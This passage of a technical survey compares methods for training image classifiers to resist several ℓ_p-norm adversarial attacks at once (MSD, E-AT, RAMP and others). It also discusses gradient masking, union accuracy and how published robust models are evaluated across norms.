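A network that matched both specialists, and failed on the same images under both attacks, would have a union accuracy of 66.2%. Max falls five points short of this ceiling. Across the paper's experiments, training to resist several attacks usually added 5 to 10 points of error.

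Most images that survive one attack also survive the other. The max network classifies 62.5% of images correctly under the ℓ_1 attack, and 61.1% of images survive both that attack and the ℓ_∞ attack. Tramèr and Boneh take this as a hint that some images are easier to classify robustly, whatever the norm.

Both networks trained on two attacks reached 100% training accuracy, so the conflict appears only on new images. This fits the theory for separable data, which guarantees robustness only on the training points. The underlying distribution could still contain a real conflict, because a sample from the distribution in Tramèr and Boneh's impossibility theorem would also contain no conflicting pairs.

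For ℓ_∞ noise combined with rotations and shifts, at least part of the loss in accuracy is avoidable. Rotating or shifting a CIFAR-10 image leaves black pixels at its edges. A program could look for these pixels, send the images that have them to a network trained on rotations, and send the rest to a network trained on ℓ_∞ noise. Tramèr and Boneh point out that this would achieve the best possible average over the two attacks, which works out to about 77%. Their avg network reached 73.0%, so training did not find a solution this good.

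### Misleading gradients on MNIST

Training against several norms at once did much worse on MNIST. With radii of 0.3 in ℓ_∞, 2 in ℓ_2 and 10 in ℓ_1, networks trained against a single norm kept 91.1%, 71.8% and 78.5% accuracy against attacks in that norm, but union accuracy was only 52.4% with max training and 49.9% with avg training.

Much of the problem comes from thresholding, which works on MNIST because nearly every pixel is either black (0) or white (1). A network trained against ℓ_∞ attacks learns first-layer filters that ignore pixel values below 0.3, and an ℓ_∞ attacker can't raise a black pixel above that value. An ℓ_1 or ℓ_2 attacker can fool the network by raising a few pixels well above 0.3, but a gradient-based attack has trouble finding those pixels. The filter's gradient is zero at a black pixel, so it doesn't show that a larger change would affect the output.

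This is gradient masking, where a network looks robust only because its gradients mislead the attack. Attacks that use only the network's predicted labels expose it. The table shows accuracy under two ℓ_2 attacks of radius 2, one that uses gradients and one that uses only predicted labels.

| Trained on | Gradient-based attack | Label-only attack |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ_∞ only | 78.1% | 14.0% |
| ℓ_2 only | 74.7% | 81.7% |
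| all three, max | 75.7% | 59.7% |

The network trained without ℓ_2 attacks does better than the ℓ_2 specialist in the first column, so gradient masking achieves a lower training loss than real robustness does. Training the ℓ_2 specialist led to a solution with a higher loss that happened to be truly robust. Adding ℓ_∞ attacks to training favors the threshold filters, which also hide the network's weakness in the other two norms.

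### Taking the steepest step

Under max, each attack searches its own ball and learns nothing from the others. Maini, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, combined the three searches into one, called multi steepest descent (MSD). It starts from a zero perturbation and repeats these steps:

1. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current perturbation.
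2. Take a separate trial step for each norm. The ℓ_∞ step moves every entry by the same amount, the ℓ_2 step follows the gradient, and the ℓ_1 step changes only the few entries with the largest gradients.
3. Move each trial result back into its own ball if it has left it.
4. Keep the result with the highest loss.

The attack can switch norms between steps, for example using ℓ_∞ steps to reach a region where the network is weak and then an ℓ_1 step to exploit it. The resulting perturbation always lies inside one of the balls, so MSD trains against the union attacker, not the affine one. The three trial steps share one gradient, which limits the computation to about twice that of single-norm training.

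On CIFAR-10, with a ResNet-18 and radii of 0.03 in ℓ_∞, 0.5 in ℓ_2 and 12 in ℓ_1, MSD reached a union accuracy of 47.0%. Avg reached 40.6% and max 34.9%, although Maini and colleagues had tuned both by hand, including shrinking the ℓ_2 ball to 0.3 during training. MSD was also easier to tune. On MNIST, it passed 50% in about 40% of the configurations they tried, while max passed 40% in only a tenth of them. The MSD network had fewer threshold filters, which may explain why label-only attacks lowered its accuracy less.

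MSD needs long attacks during training. Patil, Tuttle and colleagues (2021), in *Robustifying ℓ∞ Adversarial Training to the Union of Perturbation Models*, shortened them and measured union accuracy at nearly the same radii:

| Attack steps | 50 | 30 | 20 | 10 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSD | 47.0% | 44.9% | 37.3% | 33.3% | 12.6% |
| avg | 40.4% | – | 40.4% | 38.9% | 33.7% |

The difference may arise because MSD has to divide its steps among the norms, while avg runs a separate attack for each.

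Patil and colleagues propose SNAP, an alternative that needs less computation. It adds random noise to a network's input during ordinary ℓ_∞ training and learns how much to add to each entry. Adding SNAP to TRADES, a widely used single-norm method, raised union accuracy from 19.7% to 41.2% and increased training time by about 10%. Laplace noise worked best, probably because it occasionally makes large changes to single entries, as an ℓ_1 attacker does.

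### Learning the weights on the attacks

Avg gives every attack the same weight, and max gives all the weight to one. Wang, Zhang and colleagues, in *Adversarial Attack Generation Empowered by Min-Max Optimization* (2021), let the weights vary between these extremes. For K attacks with losses L_1 to L_K on an image, their method, AMPGD, looks for the weights that solve

$$\max_{w}\ \sum_{i=1}^{K} w_i L_i-\frac{\tau}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\Big(w_i-\frac1K\Big)^2$$

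where the weights are non-negative and sum to one. The first term favours the most damaging attack, and the second pulls the weights back toward equality. As long as no weight reaches zero, the solution is

$$w_i=\frac1K+\frac{L_i-\bar L}{\tau}$$

where L̄ is the average loss. For losses of 1, 1.5 and 2 and τ = 3, the weights are 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2. A very large τ gives avg, and τ = 0 gives max. In practice AMPGD improves the weights and the perturbations together, a step at a time, which makes it about 15% slower than avg or max.

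The next table compares union accuracy under the four rules. Within each row, the radii, architecture and data are the same. The ceiling is again the lowest accuracy that any specialist reaches on its own norm, excluding an ℓ_1 specialist on CIFAR-10 whose training failed.

| Setting (radii in ℓ_∞, ℓ_2, ℓ_1) | Ceiling | avg | max | MSD | AMPGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (0.3, 2, 10) | 69.2% | 34.9% | 42.1% | 58.4% | 64.1% |
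| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 (0.03, 0.5, 12) | 50.7% | 40.6% | 34.9% | 47.0% | 48.7% |
| CIFAR-10, wide ResNet (4/255, none, 7.8) | 66.2% | 59.4% | 61.1% | 63.2% | – |

On MNIST, AMPGD cut the shortfall to 5 points, from 27 with max training. Some of that progress disappears under AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks that needs no tuning. AMPGD's accuracy falls to 59.3% on MNIST and 46.2% on CIFAR-10, and MSD's to 55.9% and 44.1%, but the order of the methods stays the same. The MSD results come from 1,000 test images, so differences of one or two points could be due to chance.

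The choice of test attacks can matter as much as the training rule. Maini and colleagues tested the same MNIST network in two ways. It scored 65.2% when they imitated Tramèr and Boneh's tests, and 58.4% when they used more kinds of attack with ten random restarts of each.

### Using one attack at a time

The rule that needs the least compute picks one norm at random for each batch of training images and runs only that norm's attack. Madaan and colleagues introduced this as stochastic adversarial training (SAT). It takes about as much compute as training on a single norm, and over many batches it minimizes the same average loss as avg, so the two should produce similar networks.

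In *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single l_p-Threat Models via Quick Fine-Tuning*, Croce and Hein (2022) introduce extreme norms adversarial training (E-AT), which uses only ℓ_1 and ℓ_∞ attacks. It omits ℓ_2 attacks because, by their convex hull theorem, an affine classifier that withstands all perturbations in the usual ℓ_1 and ℓ_∞ balls on CIFAR-10 also withstands those in the usual ℓ_2 ball. E-AT uses one attack per batch and chooses between the two in proportion to the network's recent error under each. If the network fails on 90% of training images under ℓ_1 attack and on 50% under ℓ_∞ attack, then 64% of the batches use ℓ_1.

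E-AT can also fine-tune a network already trained against a single norm. Croce and Hein used it to train an ℓ_∞-trained ResNet-18 for three more epochs (passes through the training data), which raised its union accuracy from 7.7% to 42.2%. Max also reached 42.2% and MSD reached 42.6%, but E-AT took 160 seconds per epoch, compared with 466 for max and 306 for MSD. On ImageNet, which has a thousand classes and over a million images, a single epoch raised the union accuracy of an ℓ_∞-trained ResNet-50 from zero to 21.7%.

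### RAMP

A network converted this way loses some of its original robustness. Jiang and Singh, in *RAMP* (2024), found that an ℓ_∞-trained network lost much of its ℓ_∞ accuracy on the training images after only one epoch of E-AT. RAMP has one component to limit this loss and another to protect clean accuracy.

The first component, logit pairing, works on the two norms that conflict most. To find them, Jiang and Singh train a specialist for each norm and take the two with the lowest accuracy against their own attacks. At the standard CIFAR-10 radii these are ℓ_∞ and ℓ_1. In each batch, RAMP attacks every image in both norms and selects the images that the network still classifies correctly under the ℓ_∞ attack. For those images, an extra loss term pulls the network's predictions under the ℓ_1 attack toward its predictions under the ℓ_∞ attack. The full loss is

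$$L=L_{\max}+\lambda\cdot\text{average of}\ \sum_{j}p_j\log\frac{p_j}{r_j}$$

where L_max is the max loss over the two norms, and p_j and r_j are the probabilities that the network gives class j under the ℓ_∞ and ℓ_1 attacks. Suppose the network says "cat" with 70% confidence under the ℓ_∞ attack but only 30% under the ℓ_1 attack, and "dog" otherwise. The extra term is then 0.34, and it falls to zero when the two predictions agree. The term ignores images that already fail under ℓ_∞, since copying a wrong answer would not help.

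The second component, gradient projection, reuses what the network can learn from clean images. Starting from the same weights, RAMP runs one epoch of ordinary training and one of adversarial training. Call the resulting changes to one layer's weights g_n and g_a, and the angle between them φ. RAMP then changes the layer by

$$\tfrac12\,g_a+\tfrac12\max(\cos\varphi,0)\,g_n$$

RAMP discards the ordinary training update for a layer if its cosine with the adversarial training update is negative, which means the two updates conflict. The extra epoch of ordinary training adds little time because it involves no attacks. On a ResNet-18, it takes 6 seconds, compared with 78 for an epoch of standard adversarial training.

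Jiang and Singh also prove that the combined update is usually closer than g_a alone to the update that unlimited data would give. But their proof is for the projection of g_a onto g_n, which matches the formula above only if the two updates have the same length. The experimental evidence is more direct. With ℓ_∞ attacks alone, adding gradient projection to adversarial training raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 47.4% to 48.3% and clean accuracy from 84.2% to 84.5%. Both gains are small, but they show that the method can improve robustness without lowering clean accuracy.

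### The rules on the same network

The fairest comparison uses a ResNet-18 trained from scratch on CIFAR-10, with radii of 8/255, 0.5 and 12. Croce and Hein ran all the methods below except RAMP. The cost column shows each method's time per epoch relative to ℓ_∞ training.

| Training rule | Clean | ℓ_∞ | ℓ_2 | ℓ_1 | Union | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ_∞ only | 84.0% | 48.1% | 59.7% | 6.3% | 6.3% | 1 |
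| ℓ_2 only | 88.9% | 27.3% | 68.7% | 25.3% | 20.9% | – |
| ℓ_1 only | 85.9% | 22.1% | 64.9% | 59.5% | 22.1% | – |
| SAT | 83.9% | 40.7% | 68.0% | 54.0% | 40.4% | 1.1 |
| avg | 84.6% | 40.8% | 68.4% | 52.1% | 40.1% | 3.2 |
| E-AT | 81.9% | 43.0% | 66.4% | 53.0% | 42.4% | 1.1 |
| MSD | 81.1% | 44.9% | 65.9% | 49.5% | 43.9% | 2.0 |
| max | 80.4% | 45.7% | 66.0% | 48.6% | 44.0% | 3.1 |
| RAMP | 81.2% | 46.0% | 65.8% | 48.3% | 44.6% | 2.1 |

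SAT and avg perform nearly identically, as their shared objective suggests, so avg's extra computation brings no benefit here. From SAT and avg down to RAMP, union accuracy rises because ℓ_∞ accuracy rises, while ℓ_1 accuracy falls. The better rules mainly shift training effort from ℓ_1 to ℓ_∞, the hardest of the three attacks at these radii. Nearly every image classified correctly under the ℓ_∞ attack is also classified correctly under the other two.

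Max does as well as MSD in this table, although it was 12 points behind in Maini and colleagues' experiments with almost the same radii. Weak attacks during training probably made max look worse in those experiments. Their ℓ_1 specialist kept 69.1% accuracy against the gradient-based attack it had trained on but only 8.4% against a label-only attack, so gradient masking had occurred on CIFAR-10 as well. The ℓ_1 specialist in this table keeps 59.5% under strong attacks.

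RAMP's lead over max in union accuracy, 44.6% to 44.0%, is also within the noise, since both vary by about 0.6 points between training runs. With a smaller λ, RAMP matches max's 44.0% and has 82.1% clean accuracy, 1.7 points higher than max.

RAMP has a clearer advantage in fine-tuning large networks. Starting from the same ℓ_∞-trained WideResNet-28-10, RAMP reached 52.7% union accuracy on CIFAR-10 and E-AT reached 47.9%. On the largest network tested, a WideResNet-70-16, RAMP reached 53.3% and E-AT 51.6%.

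On ImageNet, with radii of 4/255, 2 and 255, Jiang and Singh report 29.1% for RAMP and 23.4% for E-AT on a small vision transformer. Croce and Hein had reported 26.7% for E-AT with the same starting network. On a ResNet-50, Jiang and Singh report 20.9% for RAMP and 17.8% for E-AT, but their RAMP figure is slightly below the 21.7% that Croce and Hein gave for E-AT. The comparisons within each paper are fair, but figures from one paper can't be compared with figures from the other.

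### Choosing among 21 attacks

Recent work has added many more attacks. The 2026 paper on bandit optimization by Wang and colleagues uses 21, including fog, snow, blur, JPEG compression and attacks in the three norms. To see how these attacks interact, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned an ℓ_∞-trained ResNet-18 for three epochs against one attack at a time and measured how its accuracy changed under the others.

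Training on norm-bounded attacks helped against most of the visual distortions, but training on most distortions reduced robustness to norm-bounded attacks. Overall, the changes added up to a net loss of robustness. Training against one distortion, Pixel, even made the network less robust to Pixel itself, which a conflict between attacks cannot explain.

Their method, Calibrated Adversarial Sampling (CAS), runs one attack per training step and treats the choice as a multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler has to find the best of several slot machines while playing them. An attack earns a reward in two ways:

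- Its own loss has been falling over its most recent uses. CAS fits a line to the logarithm of the loss, so attacks with large and small losses count equally.
- Losses under other attacks have fallen since it was used. When an attack comes up again, CAS divides the change in its log loss among the attacks that ran in between, according to how often each ran.

Suppose the ℓ_1 loss rises from 1.0 to 1.2 over four steps, three with ℓ_∞ and one with fog. The log of the loss rises by 0.18, so the reward falls by 0.14 for ℓ_∞ and by 0.05 for fog. This split is rough, because fog may have caused the whole increase. CAS relies on frequent sampling to average out such errors. It also gives a larger bonus to attacks that have been used less. After 1,000 steps, the bonus is about 1.2 for an attack used 10 times and 0.4 for one used 100 times.

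Wang and colleagues report that their method needs little computation and gives better overall robustness than SAT and E-AT. The reduced computation matters much more with 21 attacks than with three, since avg or max would require running all 21 on every image.

### Does better training remove the trade-off?

Every experiment on CIFAR-10 finds a trade-off, but it is far milder than the mutual exclusion in Tramèr and Boneh's theorem. For the ResNet-18 trained from scratch, the upper limit on union accuracy is the ℓ_∞ specialist's 48.1%, and the best rules come within about four points of it. The remaining loss is mainly in ℓ_1 accuracy, where max and RAMP are 11 points behind the ℓ_1 specialist. This loss doesn't show up in union accuracy because ℓ_∞ accuracy is the limiting factor.

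The gap between a network's original ℓ_∞ accuracy and its union accuracy after fine-tuning seems to be wider for larger networks. When Croce and Hein fine-tuned ℓ_∞-trained networks with E-AT, the gap was 6 points for the ResNet-18 and 14 for the WideResNet-70-16, which went from 65.6% in ℓ_∞ to 51.2% in the union. More capacity and more data raised the original ℓ_∞ accuracy more than the union accuracy.

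That gap may be due more to fine-tuning than to the norms. The large networks had long training against ℓ_∞ attacks and then only three epochs against several norms, and Croce and Hein found that more epochs keep raising union accuracy. RAMP also reduced the gap on the WideResNet-28-10 to about 6 points, compared with 11 for E-AT, without a longer schedule. A fair test would train a large network on several norms for as long as the single-norm networks it is compared with, but people fine-tune because such training takes so much computation.

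### Perturbations outside the union

E-AT trains on ℓ_1 and ℓ_∞ attacks but not on ℓ_2 attacks, so its ℓ_2 accuracy can test the convex hull theorem on real networks. The standard ℓ_2 ball extends well outside the union of the ℓ_1 and ℓ_∞ balls, and only the hull theorem predicts robustness throughout it. The E-AT network in the table above has 66.4% accuracy under ℓ_2 attacks, close to the 68.7% of the network trained on ℓ_2 alone. However, training on ℓ_1 alone already gives 64.9%, which weakens this support for the theorem.

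In a sharper test, Croce and Hein fine-tuned one network with several pairs of radii, ranging from 16/255 in ℓ_∞ and 6 in ℓ_1 to 4/255 in ℓ_∞ and 24 in ℓ_1. The hull formula predicts an ℓ_2 radius of about 0.62 for every pair, while the union formula predicts radii from 0.13 to 0.44. The measured ℓ_2 robustness was nearly the same for every pair, as the hull formula predicts. But all of the runs started from a network that already had 59.8% accuracy in ℓ_2, which would also tend to make their results similar.

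As expected, the prediction fails once the ℓ_2 ball is much too large to fit inside the hull. When Jiang and Singh raised the ℓ_2 radius to 1.5 and trained from scratch, E-AT's union accuracy dropped to 25.5%, compared with 35.6% for max and 37.1% for RAMP. At a radius of 1.0, where the ball already extends outside the hull, E-AT still had 47.3% accuracy in ℓ_2, and ℓ_∞ remained its weakest norm.

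Patil and colleagues give a reason that results for linear classifiers carry over this well. In a normally trained ResNet-18, ℓ_1 and ℓ_∞ perturbations spread over almost all of the roughly 3,000 directions they measured. After ℓ_∞ adversarial training, the perturbations for all three norms lay mostly within the same 250 directions. They attribute this to a flatter decision boundary, and the linear theory is exact near a perfectly flat one.

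Affine attacks test the same idea directly. Tramèr and Boneh measured the three-point drop using an attack that alternates between updating the ℓ_∞ and ℓ_1 parts of the perturbation, so affine attacks beat union attacks on a real network, but only slightly for these two norms. They didn't try combining norm attacks this way on MNIST, where masked gradients would have made the result meaningless.

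Training on several norms also helps against some attacks not used in training. Croce and Hein tested WideResNet-28-10 networks on eight unseen attacks, including patches, fog and distorted JPEG compression. The best single-norm network classified 8.6% of images correctly under all eight attacks, compared with 15.9% for the multi-norm network trained with E-AT. The benefit did not extend to random corruptions, on which the network trained only on ℓ_2 had 79.2% accuracy and the multi-norm networks had between 71% and 74%.

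## Tests of published models across norms

Researchers who train robust networks often publish the weights, so anyone can attack a model in a norm that its makers never considered. The usual source of such models is *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public leaderboard that tests more than 120 of them with AutoAttack. It ranks models separately for ℓ_∞ attacks, ℓ_2 attacks and common image corruptions. These separate rankings don't give a model's union accuracy, even if its accuracy in each norm is known.

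### Counting input by input

To measure union accuracy, a tester attacks every test input in every norm and counts only the inputs that the network classifies correctly under every attack. In the ten-input example below, ✓ means that the label stayed correct.

| Attack | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | 90% |
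| ℓ_∞ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | 50% |
| ℓ_2 | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ | 70% |
| ℓ_1 | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | 60% |
| union | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | 30% |

Union accuracy can't exceed 50% here, because only five inputs survive the ℓ_∞ attack and the other attacks can only remove more. The ℓ_1 attack removes input 4 and the ℓ_2 attack removes input 5. Union accuracy equals the lowest single-norm accuracy only when every input that survives the attack in that norm also survives the others.

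The three failure rates add up to more than 100%, so the accuracies alone would allow any union accuracy from 0% to 50%.

The union accuracy of trained networks is usually near the top of that range, because attacks in different norms tend to succeed on the same images. For the ResNet-18s trained on several norms in the previous section, union accuracy was 0.3 to 1.7 points below accuracy in the weakest norm. *S2O* (Jin, Yi and colleagues, 2026) lists eight CIFAR-10 results in which the two differ by at most 0.1 points. In most of those tests, accuracy in one norm was well below accuracy in the others, and the attack in that norm succeeded on nearly every image where the other attacks did.

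### Different numbers under one name

A tester could also report the lowest single-norm accuracy, 50% in the example, or the average, 60%. Both can be useful, but neither is the union accuracy. In *Generalist++*, Wang, Mo and colleagues (2025) define "union robustness" as the average of the ℓ_∞ and ℓ_2 accuracies under AutoAttack. Their standard adversarially trained ResNet-18 has an accuracy of 44.4% under ℓ_∞ attacks and 57.0% under ℓ_2 attacks on CIFAR-10. They list its union robustness as 50.7%, although its union accuracy in the usual sense is at most 44.4%.

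The definition can change which method looks best. Generalist++ trains one copy of a network per task and periodically merges their weights. On a ResNet-18, the version that merges an ℓ_∞ and an ℓ_2 specialist has the highest average, 55.7%, compared with 52.0% for RAMP. But its ℓ_∞ accuracy is 46.2% and RAMP's is 48.3%, so RAMP may well have the higher union accuracy. On a larger network, Generalist++ beats RAMP in both norms, so its lead there probably doesn't depend on the definition. One CIFAR-100 figure in the table, 33.8%, doesn't fit even the averaging rule, since the two accuracies are 24.2% and 38.3%, which average 31.2%.

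### Auto-ART's ten models

*AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) presents an open-source testing program and applies it to ten CIFAR-10 models from RobustBench's ℓ_∞ leaderboard. Their ℓ_∞ accuracies under AutoAttack range from 43.2% to 71.1%. Accuracy averaged over the norms was 12.3 points lower than ℓ_∞ accuracy, and accuracy in each model's worst norm was 23.5 points lower. Talluri reports results by norm for four models, all of which were least accurate under ℓ_1 attacks.

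The 23.5-point drop is to the lowest single-norm accuracy, so the drop to true union accuracy would be at least as large. The gap between average and worst-case robustness is 11.2 points, although the abstract gives it as 23.5.

I would trust the direction of this result much more than its size. The setup lists five ℓ_∞ radii from 0.01 to 0.3, five ℓ_2 radii from 0.1 to 2 and four ℓ_1 radii from 1 to 10, but no rule for getting one accuracy per norm from them. The choice of rule matters because an ℓ_∞ radius of 0.3 is almost ten times the usual one. Talluri also used three attacks in ℓ_∞, two in ℓ_2 and only one in ℓ_1, which would tend to make the models look too robust in ℓ_1.

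Ten models are enough to suggest that leading ℓ_∞-trained CIFAR-10 networks are weak in ℓ_1, but not to estimate the drop for robust models in general. All ten come from a single leaderboard, five of them from two lead authors, and Talluri reports only the mean drop, not how much it varies between models.

### Curves in place of a single radius

Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, use minimum-norm attacks, which search for the smallest perturbation that changes the label. They don't need to fix a radius in advance, because one run gives a distance for each input, and the accuracy at any radius ε is the share of inputs whose distance is above ε. Suppose five images have ℓ_2 distances of 0 (already misclassified), 0.3, 0.6, 0.9 and 1.4. Accuracy is then 60% at a radius of 0.5 and 20% at a radius of 1.

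No single attack finds the smallest perturbation every time, so Scionis and colleagues run an ensemble and keep the smallest distance found for each image. A greedy procedure builds the ensemble by repeatedly adding the attack steps that improve the curve most per query. A query is one forward or backward pass through the network, and the largest ensemble uses 12,000 queries per image.

The tests covered 20 CIFAR-10 and 10 ImageNet models, each on 1,000 images. The table gives CIFAR-10 accuracies at the usual radii. Its top row is the average for eleven ℓ_∞-trained models and excludes a twelfth, which the attacks defeated on every image.

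| Trained on | ℓ_∞, 8/255 | ℓ_2, 0.5 | ℓ_1, 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ_∞ (mean of 11) | 60.7% | 64.8% | 9.6% |
| ℓ_2 (Rade) | 44.0% | 77.1% | 43.6% |
| ℓ_1 (Jiang) | 35.7% | 62.2% | 51.7% |
| all three (MSD) | 36.0% | 58.9% | 40.3% |

The ℓ_∞-trained models lose 51 points in ℓ_1, more than twice the drop that Talluri found. The larger ℓ_1 radius and the stronger attacks probably account for much of the difference.

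The ℓ_2-trained network by Rade is more accurate than the MSD network in every norm, even though the latter was trained on all three. A good single-norm recipe can therefore beat an older multi-norm one on the multi-norm test. This isn't evidence that ℓ_2 training is better, because the two networks differ in more than the training norm.

Rankings also depend on the radius within a single norm, because the curves of different models cross. When Scionis and colleagues varied the ℓ_2 radius on CIFAR-10, 17 of the 20 models moved by at least five places. They therefore rank models by the area under the whole curve, divided by the area under the curve of an imaginary best defence. For each image, this defence matches the largest distance that any model in the pool achieves. The network that comes first in ℓ_∞, with a score of 87.7, scores only 25.5 in ℓ_1.

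These scores depend on which models are in the pool, and they count robustness at radii far above the usual ones, which a user may not care about. Scionis and colleagues also treat each norm separately. But if distances were available for the same images in every norm, union accuracy would be easy to compute for any set of radii. It is the fraction of images whose distance in each norm is above that norm's radius.

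### Benchmarks with many kinds of attack

In *MultiRobustBench*, Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2023) tested 16 CIFAR-10 models against nine types of attack, each at 20 strengths. Besides ℓ_1, ℓ_2 and ℓ_∞ attacks, these include colour shifts, small movements of pixels, elastic distortions, two attacks based on JPEG compression, and changes that are small according to LPIPS, a learned measure of visual similarity.

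The main score, the competitiveness ratio, is 100 times a model's accuracy under an attack, divided by the accuracy of a specialist, a ResNet-18 trained against exactly that attack. A model with 30% accuracy where the specialist has 40% scores 75. The best model averaged 67.76 over all the attacks, but no model scored above 3.30 on its worst attack. Accuracy there was therefore at most 3.3%, while random guessing among ten classes gets 10%. An attacker who could pick a different attack for each image would reduce accuracy at least as much.

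The multi-norm models had trained on fewer than 9% of the attacks in the test, so their worst-case scores mostly measure how well robustness transfers to attacks left out of training. This makes the poor scores weaker evidence against multi-norm training. Attacks that move pixels around were generally the hardest, and no model scored above 38.5 on elastic distortions.

The average scores fit the pattern in the table above. The top-scoring model was trained on all three norms with extra data. An ℓ_2-trained network with a million synthetic images came second (65.4), ahead of a model trained with the winner's method but no extra data (63.5). In separate experiments with LPIPS-based training, Dai and colleagues found that longer training raised the average score but lowered the worst-case score, because robustness to elastic distortions fell.

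Their other score, the stability constant, is harder to use. It is the largest ratio of the change in the model's accuracy to the change in difficulty, over pairs of attacks that are almost equally difficult for specialists and include one attack from training. When the two difficulties are nearly identical, the denominator is tiny, which may be why the scores in the top entries range from 1.75 to 5,823.

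According to Talluri, a 2025 follow-up by Dai and others trains models continually as new attacks appear, using more than 100 combinations of attacks. Auto-ART, like MultiRobustBench, reports a "competitiveness ratio" and a "stability constant", but it uses different formulas, so the two sets of scores can't be compared. Scionis and colleagues add ℓ_0 attacks but leave out colour, spatial and other changes that no norm describes well.

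### Attacks that miss

All of these accuracies are upper limits, because even AutoAttack misses a fair number of successful perturbations. On one ImageNet model at an ℓ_2 radius of 3, AutoAttack left 20.3% of images correctly classified, and the ensemble of attacks built by Scionis and colleagues lowered this to 15.5%. At AutoAttack's own radii, the ensemble was at least as strong as AutoAttack in 62 of 90 combinations of model and norm, but in only 13 of the 30 that used ℓ_∞. The ensemble's attacks all rely on gradients, so masked gradients like those in the MNIST experiments could cause all of them to miss successful perturbations.

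Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026) show in *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* that a standard ℓ_1 attack can miss successful perturbations. They cap the change to any single entry, so the perturbation must lie in both an ℓ_1 ball and an ℓ_∞ ball. On an ImageNet vision transformer, the attack fooled the model on 63.5% of the images without a cap and 78.8% with a cap of 32/255. Every capped perturbation is also allowed without the cap, so a perfect attack would do at least as well without it. The uncapped attack must therefore have missed successful perturbations for at least 15% of the images.

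The choice of attack matters just as much on robust models. One attack succeeded on 20.8% of the images against an ℓ_∞-trained ImageNet transformer at an ℓ_1 radius of 20, while another, SLIDE, succeeded on 6.0% at the same radius. Testing with SLIDE alone would have made the model look much more robust in ℓ_1 than it is.

The cap also helps explain why ℓ_∞-trained models are weak in ℓ_1. On ordinary classifiers, the attacks kept at least 95% of their successes under a cap of 32/255 or lower. On the two ℓ_∞-trained transformers, the stronger attack kept less than 95% at every cap Shirian and colleagues tried, up to 64/255. ℓ_∞ training makes these models resist small changes everywhere, so the attack needs a few large ones.

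### The radii decide which norm looks weakest

A model looks weak against a norm when that norm's radius is large compared with the others. The table shows results for RAMP on CIFAR-10 at three sets of radii, with a separate ResNet-18 trained for each. The middle row is from Jiang and Singh, and the others are from Jin and colleagues.

| Radii (ℓ_∞, ℓ_2, ℓ_1) | ℓ_∞ | ℓ_2 | ℓ_1 | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
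| 2/255, 0.5, 12 | 73.3% | 64.9% | 59.1% | 59.1% |
| 8/255, 0.5, 12 | 46.0% | 65.8% | 48.3% | 44.6% |
| 8/255, 1.5, 12 | 43.4% | 37.2% | 51.1% | 37.1% |

Each row has a different weakest norm. "Which norm is this method worst at?" has no answer until somebody fixes the radii.

ℓ_1 is the weak point of ℓ_∞-trained models on CIFAR-10 at the usual radii, but not in every ImageNet test. Scionis and colleagues used ImageNet radii of 4/255 in ℓ_∞, 3 in ℓ_2 and 40 in ℓ_1, and all ten of their ℓ_∞-trained models were weakest in ℓ_2. Wang and colleagues used an ℓ_2 radius of only 0.25 on ImageNet, and their standard ResNet-50 kept 57.3% accuracy under ℓ_2 attacks and 35.0% under ℓ_∞ attacks. The RAMP and E-AT experiments on ImageNet used an ℓ_1 radius more than six times as large as that of Scionis and colleagues.

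A tester can make the norms comparable by choosing radii at which the specialists do equally well. At the usual CIFAR-10 radii, the ResNet-18 specialists in the previous section did worst in ℓ_∞, so the tester would have to raise the ℓ_1 and ℓ_2 radii or lower the ℓ_∞ radius. The competitiveness ratio makes a similar correction after the test by dividing by the specialist's accuracy. Both approaches measure difficulty by what current training methods can achieve, which is a poor guide to how large a change an attacker could make before a person noticed.
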